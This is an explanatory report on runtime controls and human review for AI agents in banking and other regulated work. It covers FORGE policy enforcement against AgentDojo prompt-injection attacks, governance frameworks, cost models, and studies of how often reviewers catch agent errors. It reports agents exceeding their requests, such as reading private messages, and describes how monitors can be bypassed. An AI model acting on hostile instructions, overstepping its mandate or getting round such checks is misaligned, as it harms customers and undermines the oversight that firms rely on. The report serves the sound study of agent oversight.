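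FORGE reduced the completion of ordinary tasks much more on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel and office tasks in which some of the material the agent reads contains hostile instructions. The agent ran on GPT-4o and received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of results. With the reminder alone, 14.1% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks. With FORGE, 0.9% of attacks succeeded, but completion fell to 62.5%. Under a stricter policy, 0.6% of attacks succeeded and completion fell to 33.2%.

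The stricter policy blocks any action with consequences once the agent has read untrusted material. That would be unworkable in a complaints department, where the agent begins every case by reading a letter from a member of the public. The milder policy checks where the details of each action came from. It would allow a refund if the bank had asked the agent to settle the complaint and the account number came from the bank's records, even though the agent had read the letter.

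A simpler defence did fairly well in the same test. A model chose a short list of tools at the start of each task, and the agent could use only those. The agent completed 73.4% of ordinary tasks, and 3.1% of attacks succeeded. FORGE's milder policy stopped two more attacks per hundred, but the agent completed about eleven fewer ordinary tasks per hundred. That could be a good trade-off for an agent that moves money but a poor one for an agent that books meeting rooms.

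GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may finish more tasks after a block. GPT-4o finished 36 of the 151 ordinary AgentDojo tasks in which FORGE's milder policy blocked something. The newer models in the airline test finished 52 out of 68 after a block. The tasks and rules were different, so this is only a hint that better agents more often find a permitted way to finish a task.

The checks take almost no time. With 32 agents running at once, FORGE's median decision took 0.19 milliseconds, or 0.72 milliseconds including the exchange with the agent's software. Average running time in the customer-service tests rose by less than 7%. A check this fast could run on every card payment, much as brokers already apply automatic limits to orders before they reach the market.

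### What the guarantee depends on

Palumbo and colleagues can guarantee that an action the policy denies never runs, but only under certain conditions, one of which is that the policy is right. Reddy and colleagues compared their checks' decisions with the correct solutions. The cancellation check was right all 161 times it blocked something, while the baggage check was wrong in 40 of its 42 blocks. Both checks applied fixed rules with perfect consistency. Unlike a careless reviewer, whose mistakes are scattered, a bad rule makes the same mistake with every customer it covers. If the rule wrongly blocks actions, customers will complain and the bank will find out, but a rule that allows too much may go unnoticed for much longer.

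Even when a firm's written policy can be expressed as rules, translating it can also introduce errors. Palumbo and colleagues had a language model translate the airline policy into Datalog five times. Two of the translations did as well as the human-written version. The worst blocked a legitimate cancellation in all five attempts at one task because it required an approved reason, such as illness, for every cancellation. The airline required one only from travellers relying on their insurance.

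The researchers had checked each translation against recorded decisions before using it. But the records behind the faulty translation contained no cancellation that the policy allowed, so a rule that refused every cancellation would also have passed. A bank can make the same mistake if it tests a refund rule only on refunds it wants to stop, so it also needs to test the rule on many refunds that should go through.

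The guarantee also requires the monitor to cover every route to the outside world and to receive accurate facts. FORGE monitors only calls made through the agent software it supports or through two common programming libraries for web requests, so it misses a program that opens its own network connection. In a bank, an agent that could also operate the payment screen as an employee does could bypass the £250 rule, unless the bank put the limit in the payment system too. Accurate facts depend on routine record-keeping. If the staff directory still lists a former manager, the rule will accept that person's approval.

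A bank must also decide what happens when a check breaks down. Reddy and colleagues let the call proceed if a check crashed, so that faulty code would not hold up the agent. That is reasonable in an experiment, but a bank would probably want payments to wait.

Built-in enforcement can also miss what an agent writes. The 0.9% on AgentDojo included attempts that FORGE had blocked but the benchmark still counted. Without them the figure was 0.2%, and every remaining case was in the wording of the agent's final reply, which FORGE did not check.

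## The case for dividing the work by type of action

A third group would let software decide whatever a written rule can settle and leave the rest to people. At the bank, software would refund a £12 fee that the bank's records show it charged twice, block a refund to an account in someone else's name, and hold the widow's £400 for a manager. People who hold this view disagree mostly about which decisions to give to software and which to people.

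### Who recommends a split

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is one of the fullest statements of this position. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency, offers it as advice, and CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes it as a best-practice guide.

IMDA wants firms to rely on fixed limits, such as removing an agent's access to a tool, rather than on instructions in the prompt. It accepts guard models for risks that are hard to define, such as harmful content, and suggests more monitoring or human review wherever a limit is less dependable. It would have people approve high-stakes actions, such as final decisions in healthcare or law; irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data; and behaviour that is unusual for the agent, such as choosing a delivery route twice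 as long as the median. If no approver is available, or the agent attempts something that no approval policy covers, the software should refuse.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, worked with banks and technology firms on a more mechanical version, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), published in July 2026. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, before any action runs, software confirms which registered agent is making the request, looks up the rules that apply and chooses one of four outcomes: deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe. "Observe" lets the action go ahead but flags it for monitoring, according to Fintech News Singapore. Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) reports that MAS chose this design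 because agents increasingly act too fast for practical human oversight. Banks don't have to adopt SAFR, which is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

The FSB's risk-based approach to oversight also belongs in this group. Its draft suggested streamlined controls for low-risk uses and said a bank's board could prohibit fully automated decisions in critical parts of the business. Some firms that sell decision software also favour a split. In Adam Mills's *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?* (2026), Maik Taro Wehmeyer, who runs one such firm, Taktile, describes a process for insurance claims in which an agent extracts the facts from the documents, fixed rules apply the insurer's policy, and unusual claims go to a person.

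### What decides where an action goes

IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need a person's approval. SAFR's case studies include agents that make routine payments on their own within a preset mandate. To choose between these approaches for a given payment, a bank has to consider other properties of the payment besides how hard it is to reverse.

The software company Dayos, one of IMDA's case studies, scored each type of IT support ticket on the severity of a mistake, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then divided the tickets into three groups. The agent now handles 60% of tickets without an engineer, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve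 it. The agent doesn't touch the last 10%, which includes security changes. Dayos saved $121,000 a year in licence fees by replacing its old ticketing system. But the case study gives no error rates, so it doesn't show whether Dayos divided the tickets correctly. The decision to let the agent reset passwords without an engineer looks doubtful. Dayos treats resets as fully reversible, but if the agent resets a password for an impostor, a later correction cannot undo what the impostor has read.

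Actions of the same type can be treated differently depending on the size of the possible loss. In one of IMDA's examples, an agent needs approval only for payments above a set amount. IMDA also considers obligations to other people when judging how hard an action is to reverse. An agent can't withdraw from a signed contract as easily as it can move a meeting it booked for the wrong day.

People can review only some of an agent's actions when it acts quickly and in high volume, and the harm from delay also limits how long an action can wait. Both limits often apply together, as with card payments, but even a single payment to complete a house purchase may be too urgent to hold overnight.

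The next property is whether anyone can write a rule for the action. Wehmeyer's example of a good fixed rule is a ban on approving customers whose business is in a particular country. Fixed rules are less useful for working out a company's finances from scattered documents, so he would give that task to an agent.

Whether a person or software can catch the mistake also matters. Wehmeyer worries most about an agent that gets something wrong "in a way that looks right". An account number with two digits swapped looks normal to a manager, but software can check it against the bank's records. By contrast, a person would immediately notice the problem with the cheerful letter to the widow, while a payment rule would not catch it.

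Sometimes the properties conflict, as when a payment is irreversible but too urgent to wait for approval. In such cases, a person can approve limits in advance. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company described in IMDA's framework, does this for its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director authorises the agent to use certain employee records and sets expense limits and a ceiling for the total transfer. Secure hardware then blocks anything outside those limits.

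A firm can also divide a single task into steps. At Bank of Singapore, agents extract figures from clients' documents and draft a memo on how each client became wealthy. People check the work after the agents have assessed the financial documents, and a person must approve the final memo.

Sorting actions by type may not be enough, because the details of an action can change its risk. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy lets a developer approve a type of command, such as one that fetches documentation, once for a whole project. If a later command looks similar but also writes an unexpected file, the software can ask for approval again. The developer has fewer requests to read, but relies on the software to recognise the suspicious command.

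### What the split costs for payments

A firm can compare controls by adding up what they cost and what they fail to prevent:

```
cost = N·f·k + N·v·c + N·e·L·(1 − s)·(1 − h·d)
```

The first term is the cost of false stops, where N is the number of actions, f is the share that the rules wrongly stop, and k is the cost of each false stop. The second is the cost of review, where people check a share v of the actions at a cost of c each. The third is the loss from errors that get through. A share e of the actions is wrong, each error costs L, and the rules stop a share s of the errors. People review a share h of the remaining errors and catch a share d of those they review.

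The inputs below are invented. They describe a bank whose agent makes payments and a law firm whose agent drafts briefs, the written arguments that lawyers file with a court.

| Invented input | Payments | Legal briefs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actions (N) | 10,000 a day | 20 |
| Share that are wrong (e) | 0.5% | 30% |
| Loss per error (L) | £2,000 | £10,000 |
| Cost of one review (c) | £1.50 | £200 |
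| Catch rate (d) | 60%, or 50% after rules | 90% |
| Share of errors that rules stop (s) | 70% | 20% |
| False stops (f) and cost of each (k) | 1% at £20 | None |

With no control, 50 payments a day are wrong and the bank loses £100,000. If people review every payment, the reviews cost £15,000 and the 20 errors they miss cost £40,000, for a total of £55,000. Rules alone let through 15 errors, which cost £30,000, and stop 100 legitimate payments, which costs £2,000, for a total of £32,000.

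The bank could then add human review for the riskiest 5% of payments. Suppose those 500 payments contain half the errors the rules missed. The assumed catch rate is lower, at 50%, because the rules have already removed the more obvious errors. The reviews cost £750 and prevent £7,500 of losses, which brings the total down to £25,250.

In this example, rules cost £23,000 less than reviewing every payment. Of that saving, £13,000 comes from replacing £15,000 of reviews with £2,000 of false stops, and £10,000 comes from stopping 70% of errors instead of 60%. Even if reviews were free, the missed errors would cost £40,000, more than the total for rules. With reviews at £15,000, the two approaches would cost the same if reviewers caught 83% of errors, or if false stops rose from 1% to 12.5% of payments.

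The benefit of adding reviewers depends on how well the bank identifies risky payments. If it chose the 5% at random, the reviews would prevent only £750 in losses, which is what they cost. Reviewing the other 95% as well would cost £14,250 and prevent £7,500 in losses, so it would be worthwhile only if the average loss per error were above £3,800.

The formula leaves out the cost of delay. If each held payment cost the bank £1 in lost goodwill, full review would cost another £10,000 a day, while review of the riskiest 5% would cost another £500.

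Averages can also hide the losses that matter most. Fifty errors of £2,000 cost the same as one error of £100,000, but a small firm might survive the fifty small losses and not the single large one. That is a reason to have people approve very large payments even when review isn't worth its cost on average.

### The same sum for legal briefs

For the law firm, the result is reversed. Six of the 20 briefs are flawed, and without any control those six cost £60,000. Reviewing all 20 costs £4,000, and the flaws that reviewers miss cost another £6,000 on average. The total is £10,000, compared with £48,000 of losses under rules alone.

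| Control | Payments, per day | 20 briefs |
|---|---|---|
| None | £100,000 | £60,000 |
| People review everything | £55,000 | £10,000 |
| Rules only | £32,000 | £48,000 |
| Rules and people | £25,250 (riskiest 5%) | £8,800 (every brief) |

Rules do badly here because they stop only a fifth of the flaws. Software can check that a cited case exists, but it has much more trouble deciding whether the case supports the argument. Rules would have to stop 83% of the flaws to match review. Review would still be the better choice if its catch rate fell to 30%, or if each review cost £2,000, so the result does not depend on the inputs being exact.

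Each review is worth paying for because the error rate is high. A review saves money when it costs less than the chance of an error multiplied by the chance that the reviewer catches it and the loss it would cause. A £200 review of a brief pays off if more than about 2% of briefs are flawed, and in this example 30% are.

Volume doesn't explain the reversal, because N multiplies every term in the formula. Twenty payments with the same rates would give the same ranking as 10,000. Volume matters because of two things the formula omits, the first of which is the cost of writing the rules. If the rules cost £100,000 to write and test, the bank's savings over reviewing every payment would cover that within five days. The law firm saves only £1,200 per 20 briefs by adding rules to its reviews, so it would need more than 80 such batches to cover the same cost.

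The second is the number of reviewers. At £30 an hour, £1.50 pays for three minutes of review. At three minutes each, reviewing 10,000 payments a day would take 500 hours, or more than 80 people working six hours each. The law firm might need only a few lawyers.

### Reviewers who see only the hard cases

One objection is that dividing the work can weaken human review. If software handles every routine payment, reviewers may forget what a normal one looks like, and new staff may never learn. IMDA acknowledges this risk. Entry-level tasks usually serve as training, and staff who no longer do them may be unable to run a critical process by hand when the agent fails. It recommends that firms identify the core skills of each job and give staff enough training and practical work to maintain those skills.

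The invented payments allow a rough estimate of the cost. Suppose reviewers also check 200 randomly chosen routine payments a day, at a cost of £300. At a 50% catch rate, they would prevent about £158 of losses, leaving a net cost of about £142 a day. If lack of practice cut the catch rate on the riskiest payments from 50% to 30%, that decline would cost the bank £3,000 a day. The extra checks would therefore be worth paying for even if they prevented only a small part of the decline.

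But checking routine payments may not train reviewers very well. Those 200 payments would contain about one error every six days, so reviewers would learn what normal payments look like but have few chances to spot a bad one. They would probably also need planted errors to find, or some cases to handle from start to finish without the agent.

Reviewers can also lose the context of an individual case if they receive only the step the software could not settle. Wehmeyer told Adam Mills that a reviewer should be able to see what information the agent used and how it reached its conclusion. The benefit of this depends on the quality of the cases the software escalates.

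The share of work that people review also tends to shrink over time. Wehmeyer says banks and insurers often automate a narrow group of simple cases first and add more as the agent proves accurate. Managers can easily track the share of cases handled without a person, but that share can keep rising while the system approves bad loans. In the payments example, cutting review from the riskiest 5% to the riskiest 1% would save £600 a day. If the errors were spread evenly within that 5%, the cut would also let through another £6,000 of losses. Managers would see the saving in the staffing budget immediately, but they might need months to trace the losses.

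## How often human reviewers catch errors

The payments example assumed that reviewers catch 60% of the errors in the work they review, and the legal example assumed 90%. Researchers have measured real catch rates by giving people work that contains known errors. In three recent experiments with AI agents, people caught between 14% and 60% of the errors.

### Experiments with AI agents

The largest of the three comes from Anthropic, whose coding agent Claude Code used to ask permission by default before running a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the research firm running the test replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Of the 1,053, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Claude Code's guard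 model, Auto Mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic used these figures to justify making Auto Mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The design may also have lowered the human score, because the testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had nothing of their own to lose. The programmer Simon Willison still finds the main conclusion believable. In a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), he agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, but he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

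Reviewers can also examine finished work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 Python programmers to complete six short tasks each with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and had a silent defect in two, meaning that it broke a requirement but passed the checks. The researchers warned in the instructions that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code, but the programmers fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). For 34 of the 43 defects they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. The share of defects fixed ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest.

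In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people who don't work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary, and seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. Some of their approvals were probably not mistakes. Thirty of the 34 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, but only seven let it announce publicly that the user was away.

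| Experiment | Reviewers | How often the agent was wrong | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people from outside software | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, silent defects | 36 programmers | 2 of 6 tasks, plus 2 with visible failures | 39% |
| Anthropic, dangerous commands | 1,053 paid testers | 1 prompt per session | 13.6% |

People caught a smaller share of errors in the experiments where errors were rarer. The tasks and reviewers differed too much between experiments to show that rarity was the cause, but the pattern fits psychologists' finding that people are more likely to miss what they're searching for when it rarely appears.

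### What approval rates can show

Most firms have not run such an experiment, but they can count approvals. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and *How we built Claude Code auto mode* earlier reported 93%. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness. If 97% of the prompts are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of them, but so might someone who refuses 3% at random. A firm can tell the two apart only if it knows which actions were wrong, so the planted commands are much better evidence than the approval rate.

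Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Commands can be almost impossible to judge, unlike plans, which are written to be read. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and traced 105 of them partly to user review. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts in a session.

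Some experienced users supervise differently. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble instead of approving each step. The figures don't show whether they interrupt at the right moments. An interruption also comes after the agent has started to act, which may be early enough to save a draft but too late to stop a payment.

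### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medical trials test a slightly different situation, in which a professional makes the decision after seeing a model's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

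The physicians given sound advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points. The flawed advice contained errors in only half the cases, so the gap on those cases would be about 28 points if the errors didn't lower scores on the others.

The trial had no group without AI, so the gap combines two effects. Physicians with flawed advice missed out on the help the others received, and some may also have dropped a diagnosis they would otherwise have got right. Only the second effect is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion against one's own judgement or the evidence.

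*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measures that effect more directly. Pathologists first estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, then saw an AI's estimate and could change their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to the AI's side. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in the other 38, or 7% of all assessments. The rate must be higher among cases where the AI was wrong, because it was often right.

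Doctors did better in a trial of AI-assisted lung diagnosis. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%, pathologists adopted a wrong AI answer when they would have been right without the AI. The AI was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so this happened in 10% of the cases where it could have. The share of AI errors that doctors missed could be higher, because the 10% leaves out doctors who would have been wrong without the AI.

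Older experiments suggest that adding a person can make results worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Working together helped when people were stronger than the AI and hurt when the AI was stronger. Firms are likely to use agents for tasks that agents do well, and a weaker human reviewer will then overrule some of the agent's correct answers.

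Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same research in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and consider that conclusion too pessimistic. The typical study lasted one session, and only 10 of the 74 papers included any feedback on whether participants had been right. Most participants therefore had no way to learn when to distrust the AI.

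### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias explains why a reviewer gives up a correct view, but many reviewers never form a correct view in the first place. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Falling attention is the obvious explanation, although people who click through prompts quickly may also see more of them and so make up more of the later figure. Falling attention can't be the whole problem, because testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

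Reviewers can also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even if they are rested. Someone who has checked 400 correct refunds in a row expects the next one to be correct, so they stop looking sooner and need stronger evidence before they object. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it in tasks such as searching X-ray images of luggage.

Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. This suggests that suspicion fades quickly, though those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

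Language models also give reasons for their answers, and *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that fluent explanations make advice seem more credible. Explanations can help a reviewer who can test them. But Berger and colleagues found that in studies where people received explanations and no feedback, the person and the AI together performed about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

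### Looking for one error in 500

Suppose the bank's agent gets one refund in 500 wrong, and a manager reviews 60 refunds a day at six minutes each. The manager would see an error about once every eight working days, or about 26 times in a 220-day working year. At the 39% catch rate for silent defects, the manager would stop about 10 of them and approve the other 16. At the 13.6% rate for dangerous commands, the manager would stop fewer than four.

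False alarms make the job harder. If the manager also questions 2% of the correct refunds, that adds about 263 mistaken objections a year, so only one objection in 26 is justified. The other 25 each delay a customer and waste a colleague's time. The manager could easily learn to object less. Someone who approved every refund unread would still be right 99.8% of the time.

At a 39% catch rate, it takes about 1,270 reviews to stop one error. Those reviews take 127 hours and cost £3,800 at £30 an hour, which makes sense for large transfers but not for £400 refunds. If software could select a smaller queue in which one refund in 20 was wrong, the same manager would review three wrong refunds a day, and stopping one would cost about £150. This assumes the catch rate stays the same, but it might rise because errors are more common, or fall because software has already removed the easy ones.

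### Does working with AI erode the skill to check it?

In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginner programmers fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Skill in the work itself therefore seems to matter, which gives weight to Mitchell and colleagues' warning that people who oversee agents lose that skill.

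The best-known evidence for such a loss comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible polyps during the examination. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% after.

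Critics doubt that AI caused the whole decline. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the two groups of patients differed and that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find. A heavier workload may also have contributed, since the study included 795 colonoscopies before AI was introduced and 1,382 afterwards, with and without AI.

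van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, suggest that doctors may have moved their attention to other parts of the examination. They regard this as safe only if hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI fails, for example through regular practice with it switched off. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors described the study as a source of hypotheses, not a definitive answer.

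A larger Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI and 27.2% after its removal, a difference that chance could explain. Inexperienced doctors found polyps more often with the AI, but had no significant gain or loss after its removal.

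The timing may explain the disagreement. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when the researchers measured their unaided performance, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss may be temporary. A bank whose staff work with an agent every day is more like the Polish case. Still, *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. Both colonoscopy studies also measured how well doctors find polyps unaided, not how well they notice an AI's mistakes.

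### Which remedies work?

The evidence for having reviewers record their own view first, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, is mixed. *AI Consilium* summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second, though doctors working with the AI did not reliably beat the AI alone. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* gave their own estimates first and still abandoned 38 correct ones. Recording a first view at least lets a firm see when the AI changed a reviewer's mind and whether the change was for the better.

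Planted errors can measure reviewers' catch rate, and some indirect evidence suggests they could also improve it. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the next three. Their catch rate rose from 28% to 51%, but all of them received this feedback, so practice may explain part of the gain. Berger and colleagues found that explanations were associated with better results when participants also learned whether they had been right, but none of the studies they reanalysed had compared feedback with no feedback.

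If the bank planted one wrong refund in every 50, each manager would see about one a day. Ten managers would see 240 in a month of 20 working days, enough to estimate the team's catch rate to within about six percentage points. The planted cases would have to resemble the agent's real mistakes, and software would have to stop the bank from paying them.

Reviewers can be given fewer actions to check, but that doesn't necessarily make them more careful. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Code asks for permission 84% less often when it works inside a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer where it can do little damage. In one of Yan's groups, a guard model let eight harmless actions through and sent the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went too far. Participants blocked 53.9% of those seven, no better than the group that reviewed all 18 actions.

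Another group chose their own rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. These participants saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but approved 67% of the unrequested actions that reached them, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed everything. Yan assigned some later recruits only to this group, so the comparison was not fully random. The study also took about 11 minutes, which is too short to show whether a lighter caseload helps people who review all day.

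Giving reviewers more time may make their mistakes smaller but not less frequent. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not change how often pathologists abandoned a correct answer, but it made their estimates less accurate when they did.

A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, a single programmer caught 75% of the defects on the easiest task and 8% on the hardest, an average of about 42%. The study had no second reviewers, but by calculation, two programmers working separately would be expected to catch 94% and 15%, an average of 55%. If both tasks had been equally difficult, the second programmer would have raised the average to 66%.

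The most direct test of a remedy is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, in which 72 physicians with AI training received ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations on six cases, three of them with deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average score from three other models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial does not show whether the accuracy information, the rating or both made the difference, and the rating would fail if the other models made the same mistake as ChatGPT.

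*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a screen that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not improve meaningfully.

A firm could also have people check for dangerous actions that a guard model misses, but Anthropic's figures suggest this would add little. Auto Mode let through 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers had refused only six of those. Adding their refusals to the guard's would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. But attentive people do catch dangerous actions in their own work. An earlier Anthropic test used 52 such actions from real sessions, some of which employees had refused, and the guard missed 17% of the 52. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

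### How far the results apply to regulated work

Reviewing medical images is fairly different from supervising an AI agent. A pathologist can see most of the relevant evidence in one image, while a manager checking a refund may have to compare a phone note, a list of fees and a proposed payment. The imaging studies are therefore better evidence of how advice influences professionals than of how well people can follow an agent's steps. Coding is a closer comparison because programmers supervise agents that act. But programmers can often run the code to see whether it works, while issuing a refund doesn't show whether the bank treated the customer fairly.

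The experiments could make reviewers look better or worse than they are in practice. In most of them, errors were far more common than a bank would tolerate, which probably raised the catch rate. But the participants risked little by being wrong, which could have lowered it. A lawyer who signs a court filing has much more at stake, although lawyers have still filed citations to cases that do not exist.

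A firm therefore can't assume that its own reviewers would match the catch rates in these studies, and it shouldn't assume a high rate either. If the reviewers in the payments example caught only 13.6% of errors, checking every payment would cost £15,000 a day and prevent £13,600 of losses.

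## What machine-readable rules can and cannot decide

If reviewers miss a large share of an agent's errors, a bank has good reason to let software make every decision that software can make correctly. The number of such decisions depends largely on how the bank's duties are worded.

### Three kinds of duty

Software can fully test compliance with some duties, such as the £250 refund limit and the requirement in the FCA's *DISP 1.3 Complaints handling rules* that customers be able to complain free of charge. For the second, a program can look for any fee attached to a complaint.

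Other duties are only partly testable. Suppose a letter that rejects a complaint must clearly tell the customer about the ombudsman. A program can confirm that the letter contains the right paragraph and address, but not that the customer will notice the paragraph on the fourth page or understand it. A bank can reduce this problem by having people approve standard wording once, so that software only has to check that the agent hasn't changed it. But the agent might still contradict that wording elsewhere in the letter, for example by writing that the bank's decision is final.

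The third kind of duty requires judgement, like an adviser's duty to recommend suitable investments. Software can block a fund that exceeds the risk level the client chose on a form, but it can't detect that the client misunderstood the form. The FCA's *DISP 1.4 Complaints resolution rules* also call for judgement, because they require a firm to assess each complaint fairly and decide what redress may be appropriate. The manager's decision to pay the widow £400 instead of £340 depended on what she could reasonably have understood from a phone call, which no field in the bank's records contains.

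The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) why rules can't settle every case. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers a car, but its words don't settle whether it covers roller skates or a child's electric toy car, a problem Hart called open texture. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and they often haven't decided what they would want until a case arises. Where cases vary widely, they may deliberately choose a broad standard, such as "reasonable care", "suitable" or "fair", and leave others to apply it. A bank that replaces "fair" with twelve conditions automates its own interpretation of the duty, and the ombudsman may interpret it differently.

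Even a limit on refund amounts leaves some room for interpretation. Someone has to decide whether a £300 goodwill payment counts as a refund before software can apply the limit to it.

People also disagree about whether an agent followed a written policy. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) and a colleague separately labelled 120 simulated customer-service conversations from tau2-bench and agreed on policy compliance in 65% of them. After they met to settle on a common criterion and judged the conversations again, agreement rose only to 74%. The policy was a fairly short one for an airline or a shop, so a bank shouldn't expect its staff to agree much more often about fairness.

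### Santander's test of external gates

Santander's AI lab has tested how much external rules can add to a written policy. In *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026) generated 300 artificial banking cases, including credit applications, fraud alerts and sanctions checks. Each case had a risk score, a score for how complete the file was, an amount and up to five warning flags. The language model Llama 3.1 70B had to approve, approve conditionally, escalate, defer or decline each case, and give its reasons.

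In one version of the test, the model had only a written policy in its prompt. In the other, the researchers added controls outside the model. Fixed gates decided the clearest cases, which made up 32.7% of the total. For example, they declined cases with a sanctions flag and a risk score above 0.9, and deferred any case with a completeness score below 0.15. Other controls rejected very short or repetitive reasons, produced three candidate answers before choosing one, and protected the random numbers from manipulation.

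The researchers examined whether deferrals gave the next reviewer useful information. They counted a deferral as empty if it scored poorly on a checklist of features such as named flags, figures and causal language. In one empty deferral, the stated reason for review was "the complexity of the situation". They also measured accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), on which 1 is a perfect score and 0 is no better than chance. They repeated the test on three altered sets of 300 cases.

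| Cases | Empty deferrals, policy only | Empty deferrals, with gates | MCC, policy only | MCC, with gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 27.3% | 7.4% | 0.433 | 0.884 |
| Higher risk scores | 50.0% | 13.5% | 0.437 | 0.830 |
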